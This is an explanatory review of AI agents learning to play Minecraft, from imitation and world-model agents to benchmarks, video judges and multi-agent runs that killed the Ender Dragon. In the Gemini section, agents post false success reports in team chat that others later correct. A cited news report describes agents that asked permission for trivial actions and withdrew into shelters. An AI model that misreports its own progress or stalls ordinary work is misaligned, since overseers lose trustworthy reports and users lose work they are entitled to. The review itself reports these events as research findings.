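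Obtaining a diamond became the main task of a yearly competition held from 2019 to 2021. According to *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), iron is 20 times more common than diamond, and people usually make an iron pickaxe in under ten minutes. The organizers also offered a version of the walking task that rewards the agent at every tick for the change in its distance from the goal, so it can practise crossing terrain without having to search. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) reports that no team obtained a diamond in the first year.

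An agent can imitate a recording only if the recording includes the player's key presses, and YouTube videos don't. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in 2022 with Video PreTraining (VPT). They recorded contractors playing, along with every key press and mouse movement, and used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from video which action the player took at each moment. This is easier than deciding what to do next, because the network also sees what happened after the action. If the view swings left, it can infer that the player moved the mouse left without knowing why. The team used this model to label YouTube videos with estimated actions, then trained another network to imitate those actions using only past frames. The imitation training took nine days on 720 graphics processors. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*,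 Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report 2,541 hours of contractor recordings and 270,000 hours of labelled video.

Agents trained only by imitation made little progress. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested the better of the two imitation agents in hour-long episodes in random worlds, and it made sticks in 53% of them. It collected a little stone and iron, but only by chance, from sources such as exploding monsters and loot chests. To get further, Baker and colleagues had added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays the game and learns to repeat actions that earn rewards, here given for progress towards a diamond. The resulting agent mined diamonds and crafted diamond tools.

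### DreamerV3's imagined practice

VPT depended on human recordings. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) set out to reach a diamond without them. Their agent, DreamerV3, uses reinforcement learning from the start, but it practises mostly in a world model, a simulation that it has learned itself.

The world model compresses what the agent observes at each tick into a short code. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one tick to the next, combines this code with the agent's last action. From the summary, the model predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. It must also reconstruct the original picture. In experiments on 14 other tasks, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on this reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards.

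Dreamer practises by simulating what could happen after a moment from its past play. One network, the actor, chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the two repeat this for about 15 ticks. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after that. Training then makes the actor favour actions that led to better results than the critic estimated. In the real game, the actor responds to the current summary without simulating alternatives, so any planning Dreamer does happens during training.

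The actor tries to maximize the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau}\, r_{t+\tau}, \qquad \gamma = 0.997$$

A reward 333 ticks away, or about 17 seconds, counts for 37% of its value. One 24,000 ticks away, about the time an experienced player needs to get a diamond, counts for less than 10⁻³¹ of its value. The diamond is thus far too distant to guide the agent's first steps, so milestone rewards guide them. Dreamer gets one point the first time in each episode that it obtains each of 12 items, from the log to the diamond, and its observations include a record of which ones it already has. Dreamer isn't given the recipes, but the list of rewards follows the technology chain, which breaks one very long plan into a series of short ones.

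Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million ticks each, and all ten found diamonds. But the preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reports that by the end of training the agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, which last up to 30 minutes each. The average score was 9.1 points, which corresponds roughly to getting as far as the furnace. The best of the other algorithms they tried scored 7.1 and never found a diamond.

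Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, while expert human players need 20 to 30 minutes. The whole training run also takes nine days on one graphics processor. During that time the agent plays 64 copies of the game at once, for a total of 100 million ticks, or about 58 days of play at normal speed.

Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier in several ways. In ordinary Minecraft, a player has to hold the mouse button down for up to several hundred ticks to break a block. The researchers calculate that an untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would hold it down for 400 ticks in a row with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰, so they made blocks break within a few ticks. They argue that learning to hold a button is not what makes Minecraft interesting. That is reasonable, but the change also makes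 digging much faster, and agents search for ore by digging.

Dreamer also crafted with ready-made commands from the MineRL competition, one action per item, whereas VPT had to move items around a menu with the mouse. An agent choosing actions at random would hit the right crafting command within a second or two of having the materials. Dreamer received its inventory, health and hunger as numbers, alongside a picture of only 64 by 64 pixels. These differences make it misleading to compare Dreamer's one processor with VPT's 720. Dreamer's result is strong evidence that an agent can discover the technology chain without human examples, but weaker evidence about how well an agent can play with a person's controls.

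### Dreamer 4 and the missing diamonds

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap removed these simplifications for the next version, Dreamer 4, which sees only the screen, breaks blocks at normal speed and crafts with the mouse. It never played Minecraft during training. Instead, it learned a world model from the contractors' 2,541 hours of recordings and then practised inside that model. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes in random worlds, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Google's general-purpose model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

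The tests behind Dreamer 4's 0.7% and DreamerV3's 0.4% differ in almost every respect. Dreamer 4's task was easier in one way, because the researchers gave it a fixed sequence of prompts that led it through the intermediate tasks, so it did not have to work out the order of the technology chain. Its results therefore measure how well it carries out a plan that people wrote. Only about one in 40 of the episodes in which it got an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond. At that stage the remaining work is to find the ore and stay alive while looking, so the drop is probably due more to searching than to planning, though running out of time or dying in a cave would produce the same figures.

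### Remembering what has left the screen

These agents cannot keep track of where they have already looked, because their memory covers only a few seconds of play. Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of 9.6 seconds. STEVE-1, a version of VPT that follows written instructions, keeps its last 128 internal states, which cover 6.4 seconds. If STEVE-1 passes a cow while looking for a tree and later needs beef, it starts searching from scratch.

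*MrSteve* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2024) gives STEVE-1 a longer memory of what the agent saw, where and when. At each moment, the system encodes the last 16 frames as a list of numbers and stores it with the character's position and the time. It groups these records by place, then by visual similarity, so that each group represents one event. When the memory is full, the system deletes the oldest record from the largest group, so an hour spent in one field does not erase a single glimpse of a river.

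When MrSteve gets an instruction such as "obtain a water bucket", it compares the text with its records. If one matches closely enough, it walks to the stored position and hands the task to STEVE-1. If none does, it explores by dividing the map into squares, counting its visits to each, and heading for the least visited square, or the closest of these if several are tied. The visit counts are a crude substitute for a belief state.

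Park and colleagues tested exploration on a map of 100 by 100 blocks, with five minutes of play. MrSteve covered 84% of the map and STEVE-1 51%, and STEVE-1 revisited areas far more often. In another test, the agent had to collect a rare resource, then a common one, then the rare one again. MrSteve collected the rare resource much faster the second time, while STEVE-1 took as long as before or longer.

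The researchers also compared different ways of forgetting, using a memory too small for the whole episode:

- The agent stayed near water, walked away, and then had to return. With a memory that always dropped the oldest records, it succeeded about 60% of the time, because the water was gone from memory.
- The agent watched zombies burn up at a spot where it stayed for a while, and later had to return there. A memory sorted only by place lost the zombies among later views of the same spot and also succeeded about 60% of the time.
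- The agent saw two similar houses and had to return to the first. A memory sorted only by appearance treated them as one and succeeded about half the time.

MrSteve's memory, sorted by both place and appearance, did well on all three. Every version compared had the same information, so the differences must come from how the memory was organized.

The comparison with STEVE-1 is less controlled, because the game gave MrSteve its exact position as data and STEVE-1 saw only the picture. A human player can press F3 to display the coordinates, and Zheng and colleagues count them as part of the screen, but an agent in their benchmark would have to read them from the image. MrSteve was also tested only on the surface. Park and colleagues suggest extending the visit counts to include depth, which an agent looking for diamonds would need.

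### The tasks in Minecraft Universe

Researchers used to test each Minecraft agent on a different set of tasks, which made the agents hard to compare. MCU is an attempt to provide a common set. Zheng and colleagues built it on MineStudio, an open-source package that starts the game, runs different agents in the same way and records their play. They collected 3,452 "atomic tasks" in 11 categories, including mining, crafting, combat and building. Some come from older benchmarks or the Minecraft Wiki, and some from brainstorming sessions with experienced players and language models. Others come from the game's data. For every item that can be crafted, there is a task to craft it.

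An atomic task consists only of a goal, such as "mine stone". Zheng and colleagues have the language model GPT-4o write game commands that set up the scene, then check its own work and run the commands in the game to catch errors. For "mine diamonds", the commands supply an iron pickaxe and place diamond ore. The researchers tell GPT-4o to provide more materials than the task needs and to put creatures and objects within four blocks of the player. This keeps the tasks solvable but removes most of the searching and most of the technology chain, so in many atomic tasks little is hidden from the agent, even though it sees only the screen.

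Zheng and colleagues make longer tasks by joining atomic ones with "and" or "or", for example "find melon and mine lodestone". Joining two at a time allows nearly six million pairs. However, finding a melon does not help an agent mine lodestone, so a random pair tests whether the agent can do two things but hardly tests whether it can order steps that depend on one another. A third format, in which the agent must do one task "from scratch", starting without any tools, tests planning better because the agent has to make the tools first.

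Four agents attempted 35 tasks, with 30 random seeds each. Two were versions of VPT, one trained only by imitation and the other also by reinforcement learning to obtain diamonds. STEVE-1 received written instructions, and GROOT received a video of a person doing the task. The table gives their average "task progress" on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated as the plain mean of the scores for single tasks. Some of these averages differ from those printed in the paper.

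| Agent | Navigation | Tool use | Crafting | Mining | Combat | Building | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| STEVE-1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| VPT, imitation | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| VPT, reinforcement | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

The imitation version of VPT has the highest navigation score, although it receives no instructions. It scored 0.87 for finding a forest and 0.65 for finding a diamond, so an agent can evidently score well on these tasks by wandering about as human players do. The reinforcement version did very well at making a crafting table from scratch (0.90), which is a step towards getting a diamond, but poorly on most tasks that are not steps towards one.

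Small changes to a scene also lowered performance. Zheng and colleagues made harder versions of six tasks, and GROOT's average progress fell from 0.50 to 0.36. On the task of sleeping in a bed, it fell from 0.85 to 0.50. In the easy version, the bed stands in front of the agent on an empty plain, while in the hard version both are inside a house, where the agent sometimes clicked on a chest or walked out the door.

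In a separate experiment, the team trained agents to hunt sheep, using between 100 and 10 million different starting situations. Agents trained on few situations did well on those and badly on new ones, and the gap closed only near 10 million. Even then, agents did not learn to turn and look around when the sheep started behind them, and wandered off after other things instead.

### What a video judge can miss

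The scores in the table come from GPT-4o, which judges videos of the agents. MCU includes tasks that a program can easily check, such as obtaining a diamond, and tasks that it can't, such as decorating a cave. For each task, GPT-4o first writes criteria under six headings, including task progress, efficiency, error correction and creativity. It then gives a mark under each heading based on one in every 30 frames of the video.

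Zheng and colleagues had 20 experienced players compare pairs of videos of the same task and choose the better one, or mark the two as tied or both bad. They report that this judge picks the same winner as the players with an average F1 score of 91.5% across the six headings. The score covers only the 236 pairs in which a player picked a winner, so it doesn't measure how well the judge handles close calls or joint failures.

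The judge and people agreed least on task progress, the criterion closest to success, at 84%. Their agreement on progress was 100% for survival and exploration tasks, 73% for mining and 62% for crafting. Two smaller models did better than GPT-4o on crafting. When people and the judge scored single videos, their progress scores had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.83 between two people. The judge is therefore nearly as consistent as a human scorer overall, but it is weakest on crafting and mining, which make up most of the technology chain.

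At 20 frames per second, sampling one frame in 30 gives one picture every 1.5 seconds. An agent can click on an item or pick up a piece of ore between two pictures. The judge can also miss an item in a closed inventory, because it sees only what was on the agent's screen. And a video does not show why something happened. An agent that remembers a river and walks back to it looks much like one that finds it by chance, but Park and colleagues' experiments depend on telling the two apart.

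Partial credit also makes scores easy to misread. In one example, an agent stacked two snow blocks and put a pumpkin on top, and the judge recorded the task as partly done although no snow golem appeared. The imitation version of VPT scored 0.30 for mining a diamond from scratch, which a reader could easily take to mean that it finds a diamond in three runs out of ten, but in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's hour-long tests it rarely got beyond sticks. Partial credit does show progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide, which Zheng and colleagues see as an advantage.

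MCU's standard test set, MCU-Turbo, has 100 tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. STEVE-1 scored 31.4% on the easy version and 23.1% on the hard one. VPT, which was given no instructions, scored 29.1% and 23.0%. An agent can therefore get most of STEVE-1's score by playing like a human without knowing the goal. MCU scores are easier to interpret alongside the score of such an agent.

### Agents in 2026 and checks on the game itself

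In some newer work, the agent plays from the screen and a program with access to the game checks whether it succeeded. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) runs a separate evaluator that checks item counts, equipment and the number of creatures killed, while the agent gets only what its own interface provides. In *Mine Odyssey*, the agent declares that it has visited all the required places and an independent program verifies this, but the agent is not restricted to the screen because it can also query the game's state as text.

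The best results for agents trained to play Minecraft from the screen, as of May 2026, come from Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *GROW*. They tested on more than 800 MCU tasks but counted completed tasks. The table gives success rates:

| Agent | Finding and mining blocks | Crafting and smelting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Best earlier result | 50.4% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
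| GROW | 59.6% | 68.4% | 49.0% |

STEVE-1 completed between 3% and 8% of these tasks, far below its 31.4% progress score on MCU-Turbo. The two task sets differ, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that much of what the video judge gives credit for falls short of success.

GROW starts from a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues first trained it to imitate three million examples, each pairing a situation with the right action. They then used reinforcement learning on eight tasks, in worlds generated from different seeds than the test worlds. In each round, several copies of the agent try the same task. If a copy succeeds after *H* steps, its action at step *t* gets a reward of 0.995^(*H*−*t*), so an action 100 steps before the end gets about 0.61. Every action in a failed attempt gets zero. The method then makes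 actions with above-average rewards more likely.

This training usually treats a whole attempt as one example, but a long attempt can contain more text and images than the model accepts. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting attempts into single steps. The drawback is that the agent bases each decision on the current picture or a short run of recent ones, so the method doesn't teach it to remember a place it left minutes ago.

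The tasks in GROW's comparison are short. Earlier agents averaged 300 to 400 steps per task, while a person takes roughly 24,000 actions to reach a diamond. GROW's results show that screen-based agents have become much better at seeing, steering and using menus, but not whether such an agent could search a cave system for half an hour without going in circles. General-purpose models can also play through the screen without Minecraft-specific training, as in Xie and colleagues' *LiveCraft*.

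## Playing by writing programs

Much of the work on agents that play from the screen went into teaching them to see, steer and click. An agent that writes programs doesn't need these skills. It might send the game a short program that makes its character walk to a given spot and mine the iron ore nearby, then read a text report of what happened. People who favour this approach argue that moving a mouse well has little to do with planning. A 27-hour game lasts nearly two million ticks, and if an agent picks an action at every tick, almost all its decisions are about where to point the camera or when to release a key.

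AI agents also do much of their real work by writing code. They write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the program, and they can do the same in Minecraft. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) argue in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that complex software and business tasks demand the same long-range coding and coordination between agents as a long game.

A long goal also tests recovery. An agent that plays for a day will lose its equipment far from home and have to repair its plan, which hardly ever happens to an agent that only has to mine the block in front of it. The longest goal that Minecraft itself suggests is killing the Ender Dragon. *MineDojo* (2022), a large collection of Minecraft tasks, includes it as "Playthrough", in which the agent starts empty-handed in a new world. A program can check from the game's state whether the dragon is dead, so nobody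 has to judge the result from a video. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind VPT, called the dragon an even bigger target for AI in an April 2025 article about DreamerV3's diamonds, which Scientific American republished.

As with any semantic tool, a success is weaker evidence of the model's ability when human-written software handles more of the game.

### Voyager's library of programs

Early language models wrote plans in ordinary language, and nothing checked them. MineDojo asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, for a guide to making a gold pickaxe. The nine steps went from trees to stone, iron and gold but left out the furnace and every tool needed, so a player following them could not have collected any stone.

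A plan in the form of a program fails visibly, because the game or the programming language returns an error. Voyager, which researchers from Nvidia, Caltech and three other universities released in 2023, made use of this. According to The Decoder's *Minecraft bot Voyager programs itself using GPT-4*, the system wrote, improved and reused small programs for jobs such as opening doors, mining, crafting a pickaxe or fighting a zombie. It worked in a loop:

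1. GPT-4 received a description of the character's situation and a list of past successes and failures, and proposed the next task. This was the curriculum. An agent with a wooden pickaxe and some stone might get the task of making a stone one.
2. GPT-4 wrote a JavaScript function for the task, and Mineflayer ran it.
3. The results went back to GPT-4. They included messages from the game, such as which materials were missing, and errors from the programming language. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", learned from the error that no such item exists, and made a wooden axe instead.
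4. A second call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested what to change. After four failed rounds Voyager moved on to another task.
5. If the task was complete, Voyager stored the function in a library under a description of what it did. For later tasks it looked up the most relevant functions and gave them to GPT-4 as building blocks.

The agent stored everything it learned in the library, so it improved during play although GPT-4 itself never changed. The agent had no final goal and aimed only to discover as many different things as possible. Jim Fan, one of the researchers, called Minecraft the "perfect primordial soup" for such open-ended agents in an interview for NVIDIA's *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough*.

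Voyager reached diamond tools in one of three test runs. The researchers had supplied functions for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting and killing monsters, and GPT-4 combined them. This result therefore showed that a model could order such functions and repair its own mistakes, but people had largely worked out how to find and reach a block.

### Four Gemini agents

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu of Google DeepMind gave their agents less help and a much harder goal. They put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into one newly generated world, on Easy difficulty with cheat commands disabled. Each copy ran Google's Gemini 4 Argon model on its own cloud machine and controlled one character.

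The instructions about the game were one paragraph long. The agents had to defeat the Ender Dragon, starting from the point where new players appear, and nothing else counted as success. They could use any means allowed in survival mode, and "the players decide how to share the work". The agents also received general instructions, the same for every environment, to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. Neither set of instructions included advice on how to play.

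An agent acted by writing a JavaScript program, which ran through the standard Mineflayer library and its pathfinding plugin. The library can report the character's surroundings and carry out basic actions such as walking to a point, digging, crafting and attacking. The agent then read what the program returned, or the error, and wrote the next program. Half of the programs ran for less than 33.5 seconds. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. For the rest, it mostly waited while the model read and wrote, and the game continued around it.

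The agents also had a web search tool, so they could have looked up a guide. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the in-game programs made a network request or referred to a web source, and that the agents never mentioned a web source in their chat. This is indirect evidence that the agents relied on what the model had learned in training.

The four agents went by the names janesick, auratian, gyldenia and bulicame. Ten minutes after the first program, janesick proposed a division of labour in the game's chat. Within a minute auratian answered with a different plan, and the roles soon settled. One agent, gyldenia, looked for food, beds and flint, while bulicame dug for diamonds. Smelting iron and making tools fell to janesick, and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether, for which it found 55 blocks of lava in a village. In under two hours the team had iron tools, diamonds and a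 lit portal. The later milestones took far longer:

| Milestone | Time since the first program |
|---|---|
| Nether portal lit | 1 h 42 min |
| First blaze rod | 4 h 17 min |
| First eye of ender | 10 h 43 min |
| End portal lit | 13 h 17 min |
| First agent in the End | 13 h 33 min |
| Last healing crystal destroyed | 26 h 34 min |
| Dragon dead | 27 h 14 min |

Between the second and third milestones, the agents mainly struggled to survive the trip home with blaze powder. janesick burned to death carrying twelve portions, and a ghast, a flying monster that spits fireballs, destroyed another pile of dropped items. After the ghast attack, auratian posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix. To get ender pearls, the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high and let the endermen come to them. Endermen teleport towards a player who looks at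 them, but they are nearly three blocks tall and cannot fit inside.

The team wrote 2,783 programs before the dragon died, and 22% of them ended in an error. Like Voyager, the agents built up a store of code, including 42 helper functions. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, and all four agents wrote programs containing a function with the fix, 655 in total. More than half of the programs refer to a counter that stops leftover code from an earlier program.

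The chat also contained false reports. One of auratian's programs falsely announced a success because the code printed the message without checking, and auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later. Janesick reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder one second after burning to death, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Voyager used a separate call to GPT-4 to catch errors of this kind. Here the players caught both errors themselves, though others may have gone unnoticed.

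The 605 deaths average one per character about every eleven minutes. Waiting for the next program probably contributed. Twice as many players or faster models might have cut the total time, but Faldor and colleagues tested only this arrangement and did not run a single agent for comparison. The run therefore shows that four agents can share such a job, but not how much sharing helped. A team had almost nothing to divide in Plancraft, which has a single inventory, whereas in this run agents could gather food, dig for diamonds and smelt iron at the same time.

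The players made roughly 24,000 calls to the model up to the dragon's death. These calls used about 1.35 billion input tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write), 91% of them from a cheaper cache, and about 16 million output tokens. This comes to about $520 at Google's introductory list price, or $1,040 at the standard price. The agents took 27 hours with four characters, or about 109 character-hours in total. People take a median of 45 hours to finish Minecraft's main story, according to the website HowLongToBeat, and the fastest speedrunners take under seven minutes in a random world.

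### Locating the stronghold

The End portal is in a buried stronghold, which an agent has little hope of finding by walking and digging at random. A thrown eye of ender flies towards the stronghold, showing its direction but not its distance. Throws from two different places give two lines, and the stronghold should lie where they cross.

To do this, janesick threw one eye, moved, and threw another. Its program recorded the second eye's position every 50 milliseconds and then computed the crossing. Seen from above, a position has two coordinates, *x* (east–west) and *z* (north–south). A throw from the point (*x*₁, *z*₁) in the direction (*u*₁, *v*₁) gives the line of points (*x*₁ + *t*₁*u*₁, *z*₁ + *t*₁*v*₁), where *t*₁ is the distance in blocks. The second throw gives a line of the same form. Setting the two equal and solving for the distance along the first line gives

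$$t_1 = \frac{u_2\,(z_2 - z_1) - v_2\,(x_2 - x_1)}{u_2 v_1 - u_1 v_2}$$

The first throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and had the direction (0.3237, −0.9461). The lines crossed about 1,280 blocks from that starting point, at *x* = 17.5 + 0.3237 × 1,280 ≈ 432 and *z* = −164.5 − 0.9461 × 1,280 ≈ −1376. The portal room was actually at (463, −1406), which is √(31² + 30²) ≈ 43 blocks from where the lines crossed.

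Most of this error was in the distance. The room lies about 20 blocks to the side of the first line, but about 38 blocks further along it than the crossing. That is typical when two throws start close together. The formula divides by the sine of the angle between the two directions, apart from its sign, so when the lines are almost parallel a tiny error in either one moves the crossing a long way. Throwing from points further apart reduces the error but requires more walking. Part of the 43 blocks may not be error at all, since a stronghold has many rooms and the eye does not lead to the portal room in particular.

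The first throw reduces the possible positions in the agent's belief state to a narrow strip, and the second reduces the strip to a small patch. Eyes sometimes shatter when thrown, so the agent used scarce materials to gain information, as a good agent under partial observability should. It needed no hidden data. A human player can see the eye fly, and many players use the same trick with the coordinates that the F3 key displays. Mineflayer only made the measurement more precise.

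The agents took much longer to get there than to work out where to go. The calculation ended 10 hours and 46 minutes into the run, and the agents lit the portal two and a half hours later. On the way, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. Both auratian and janesick told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and the minute they would vanish, and bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

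### The dragon and its crystals

The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, half of the run, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game, including the number of its current behaviour phase, and wrote rules from what they saw. One rule was never to wait on the platform where players arrive, and another was to approach the dragon only while it perches. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void so that they would reappear in their beds, the empty End would unload, and the dragon would reset.

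None of this solved the main problem, which was that the dragon kept returning to full health. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on top of tall obsidian pillars were healing the dragon. It also worked out that an agent without a pickaxe could stack dirt under itself beside a pillar, punch the crystal, and dig back down by hand. The team took four hours and forty minutes to destroy all ten crystals, and gyldenia destroyed six of them. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed. The final blow came from bulicame, which had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

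This was probably not a discovery in the usual sense. Guides to the fight normally tell players to destroy the crystals first, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. The agents probably knew this all along but failed to act on it for more than seven hours. That is a weakness in planning, and it shows that knowing the game does not guarantee a good plan. It also makes the recovery more impressive, since the agents diagnosed the failure from their own records without being prompted.

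### What one success can show

Faldor and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Mineflayer reveals blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, which human players cannot see. The pathfinding plugin plans routes that people plan by eye. On Easy difficulty, monsters deal less damage than on Normal, and hunger cannot kill a character. The test measures whether a model can turn its knowledge into working programs over a day, not how well it would do in an unfamiliar game. The world's server also restarted six times, which paused the game for about 20 minutes in total. Yi and colleagues designed *EviCraft* to test how much agents gain from hidden data like that revealed by Mineflayer.

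The remaining limit is that this was a single run. If the same set-up has a probability *p* of killing the dragon in a new world, the standard exact 95% interval for *p* excludes a low value if the chance of doing at least this well would have been below 2.5%. The chance of one success in one attempt is *p*, so the lower limit is 2.5%. The upper limit is 100%, because a system that always succeeds would also have produced this result. The interval therefore rules out almost nothing except a system that practically never succeeds.

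More runs would narrow the interval quickly. If all *n* runs succeed, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 29% for three runs and 69% for ten. Ten runs at the introductory price would cost about $5,200. The interval is also valid only if nobody picked the successful run from a larger number of attempts. Faldor and colleagues meet this condition, since they report the first launch they tried.

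Success rates also depend on how long the agents may play. The Gemini team had no deadline, and after ten hours, the limit in Xie and colleagues' *LiveCraft*, it did not yet have an eye of ender.

Milestones give more information about a run than a simple yes or no. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the dragon task into 24 of them, ten up to the first diamond and 14 beyond it. However, the milestones in one run are not independent, because agents that start near a fortress and a stronghold have an easier time with everything that follows. Measuring how much the starting location matters requires runs in more worlds.

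### Earlier and later dragon kills

Faldor and colleagues name two community projects that killed the dragon shortly before the Gemini agents did. In one, Mine AI MCP, a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed it on 15 September 2026. The other, which the developer Malde put online that month, paired a planner with a second model that selected actions.

| | Mine AI MCP | Malde's agent | Google DeepMind |
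|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One | One | Four |
| Means of acting | 37 high-level commands | A model that selects actions | Programs written by the agents |
| World | Seed not reported | Fixed seed used for speedruns | Random |
| Difficulty | Normal | Peaceful | Easy |

Each run was harder than the others in some way. Claude Opus 5 faced stronger monsters than the Gemini agents and had no teammates, but it had ready-made commands for the game. The macro tools that Xie and colleagues adapted from Mine AI MCP give some idea of what such commands can do. They include one that locates the stronghold, whose position janesick had to work out from two throws, and others that destroy the crystals and shoot the dragon. Malde's agent played on Peaceful, where most monsters never appear, in a world whose layout people already knew, so it had to do much less searching and faced much less danger.

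Programs without any language model had finished the game long before. AltoClef, a bot that follows hand-written instructions, became the first to beat Minecraft fully autonomously on 24 May 2021, according to the project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *altoclef*. Enough human code can therefore kill the dragon without any AI planning, so the kill by itself does not show that a model can plan. The AI streamer Neuro-sama later beat the game in Hardcore mode, where a character has only one life, during a seven-hour livestream, according to Briefly's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Finally Completes Hardcore Minecraft, But Some Aren't Happy*. However, a livestream is weak evidence of how much a model decided and how much other software did.

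Faldor and colleagues at DeepMind believe that theirs was the first run in which AI agents finished the game without a world chosen in advance and without human-written tools for the game beyond the standard Mineflayer library, a narrower claim than their title suggests. Mineflayer's pathfinding alone replaces much of what screen-based agents have to learn, but DeepMind's agents wrote their own code for fighting, collecting, sharing and finding the stronghold, which people wrote for AltoClef. Since then, Claude Opus 5.5 has also killed the dragon in *LiveCraft*, using the macro tools while the game paused between its calls.

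Other long runs have gone less well. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that, in a 141-hour test, OpenAI's model got further than any other AI system but turned to farming after a creeper, an exploding monster, blew it up. Researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator placed 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in Minecraft for three hours and asked for a thriving civilization. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026) reports that the agents formed hierarchies, asked permission for trivial actions and never secured a lasting supply of food. After their first deaths they preferred to huddle in shelters, although dying had few consequences. By contrast, the four Gemini agents kept going despite dying 605 times. The difference may lie in the models, the size of the team or the goal,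 since success is much easier to recognize when the task is to kill a dragon than when it is to build a thriving civilization.

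## Whether the agent or its tools find hidden resources

Agents that write programs can locate ore hidden inside rock, which human players normally cannot do. The prompt in *Voyager* (2023) gives GPT-4 an example program for finding iron. The program sends the character downwards and, once a second, calls a Mineflayer command that returns the position of an iron ore block up to 32 blocks away. The command searches the loaded world data without checking for line of sight, so it also returns ore inside solid rock.

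In one call, the command searches a ball with a radius of 32 blocks, which contains about 137,000 positions. A player who digs a tunnel one block wide and two high exposes eight new positions with each block of progress, two dug out and six in the walls, floor and ceiling. Inspecting 137,000 positions this way would take about 17,000 blocks of tunnel.

Yi and colleagues built *EviCraft* (November 2026) to measure how much agents gain from tools that find hidden resources for them. They count the handwritten code inside these tools as part of the agent. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent should act only on the history of its observations, but a model with such a tool also acts on the true state of the world. If it gets a diamond, it may have done well at planning how to make the pickaxe, but its score doesn't show whether it can search.

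### Three places where hidden facts enter

Yi and colleagues distinguish three places where facts about the world can reach an agent:

- **Push:** the software puts facts into the model's input unasked, for example a list of nearby blocks or a screenshot.
- **Query:** the model asks a question, such as where the nearest known iron is, and the software answers.
- **Tool:** a tool reads the world while it runs, to choose a target or a route, and may report what it found.

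Several earlier systems restrict some of these. *ADAM* (2024) criticizes agents that rely on "omniscient data" such as exact coordinates and grids of surrounding blocks, and uses a vision model to perceive the scene instead. *MineLand* (2024) limits what its agents see and hear by distance, direction and obstacles. In *MP5* (2023), the planner learns about the scene by questioning a vision model about the current image. Yi and colleagues read the published code of these systems, without running it, and checked which places let in only what a player could perceive:

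| System | Push | Query | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | restricted | none | none |
| *Voyager* | open | open | open |
| *MineLand* | restricted | open, apart from an instruction in the prompt | open |
| *ADAM* | restricted | none | open |
| *MP5* | restricted | restricted | open |

VPT plays from the screen and has no search tools. All the others have tools that can pick targets the character has never seen. The range of these tools varies from 48 blocks in MineLand to a grid extending only five blocks each way in MP5. The entry for MP5's tools is less certain because its developers did not release all of their interface code.

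Another safeguard is to limit the agent's information to the loaded chunks. *MineNPC-Task* (Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a Microsoft benchmark where an agent helps a human player with requests such as "collect 20 oak logs". The agent may not use cheat commands, read the world's seed or scan past the loaded chunks, and a run that breaks the rule does not count. The paper calls the loaded chunks "a practical proxy for line of sight", but they are a poor proxy underground, where nearly all the blocks in a loaded chunk are out of sight.

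In one benchmark test, GPT-4o worked with eight experienced players and failed 71 of 216 subtasks, about 33%. The classified failures include 24 from faulty code and ten from missing or misused tools. None of the five failure categories is for failing to find a resource, as one would expect if the tools did the searching. But the human players sometimes gave the agent coordinates, so the benchmark cannot show how much the tools contributed.

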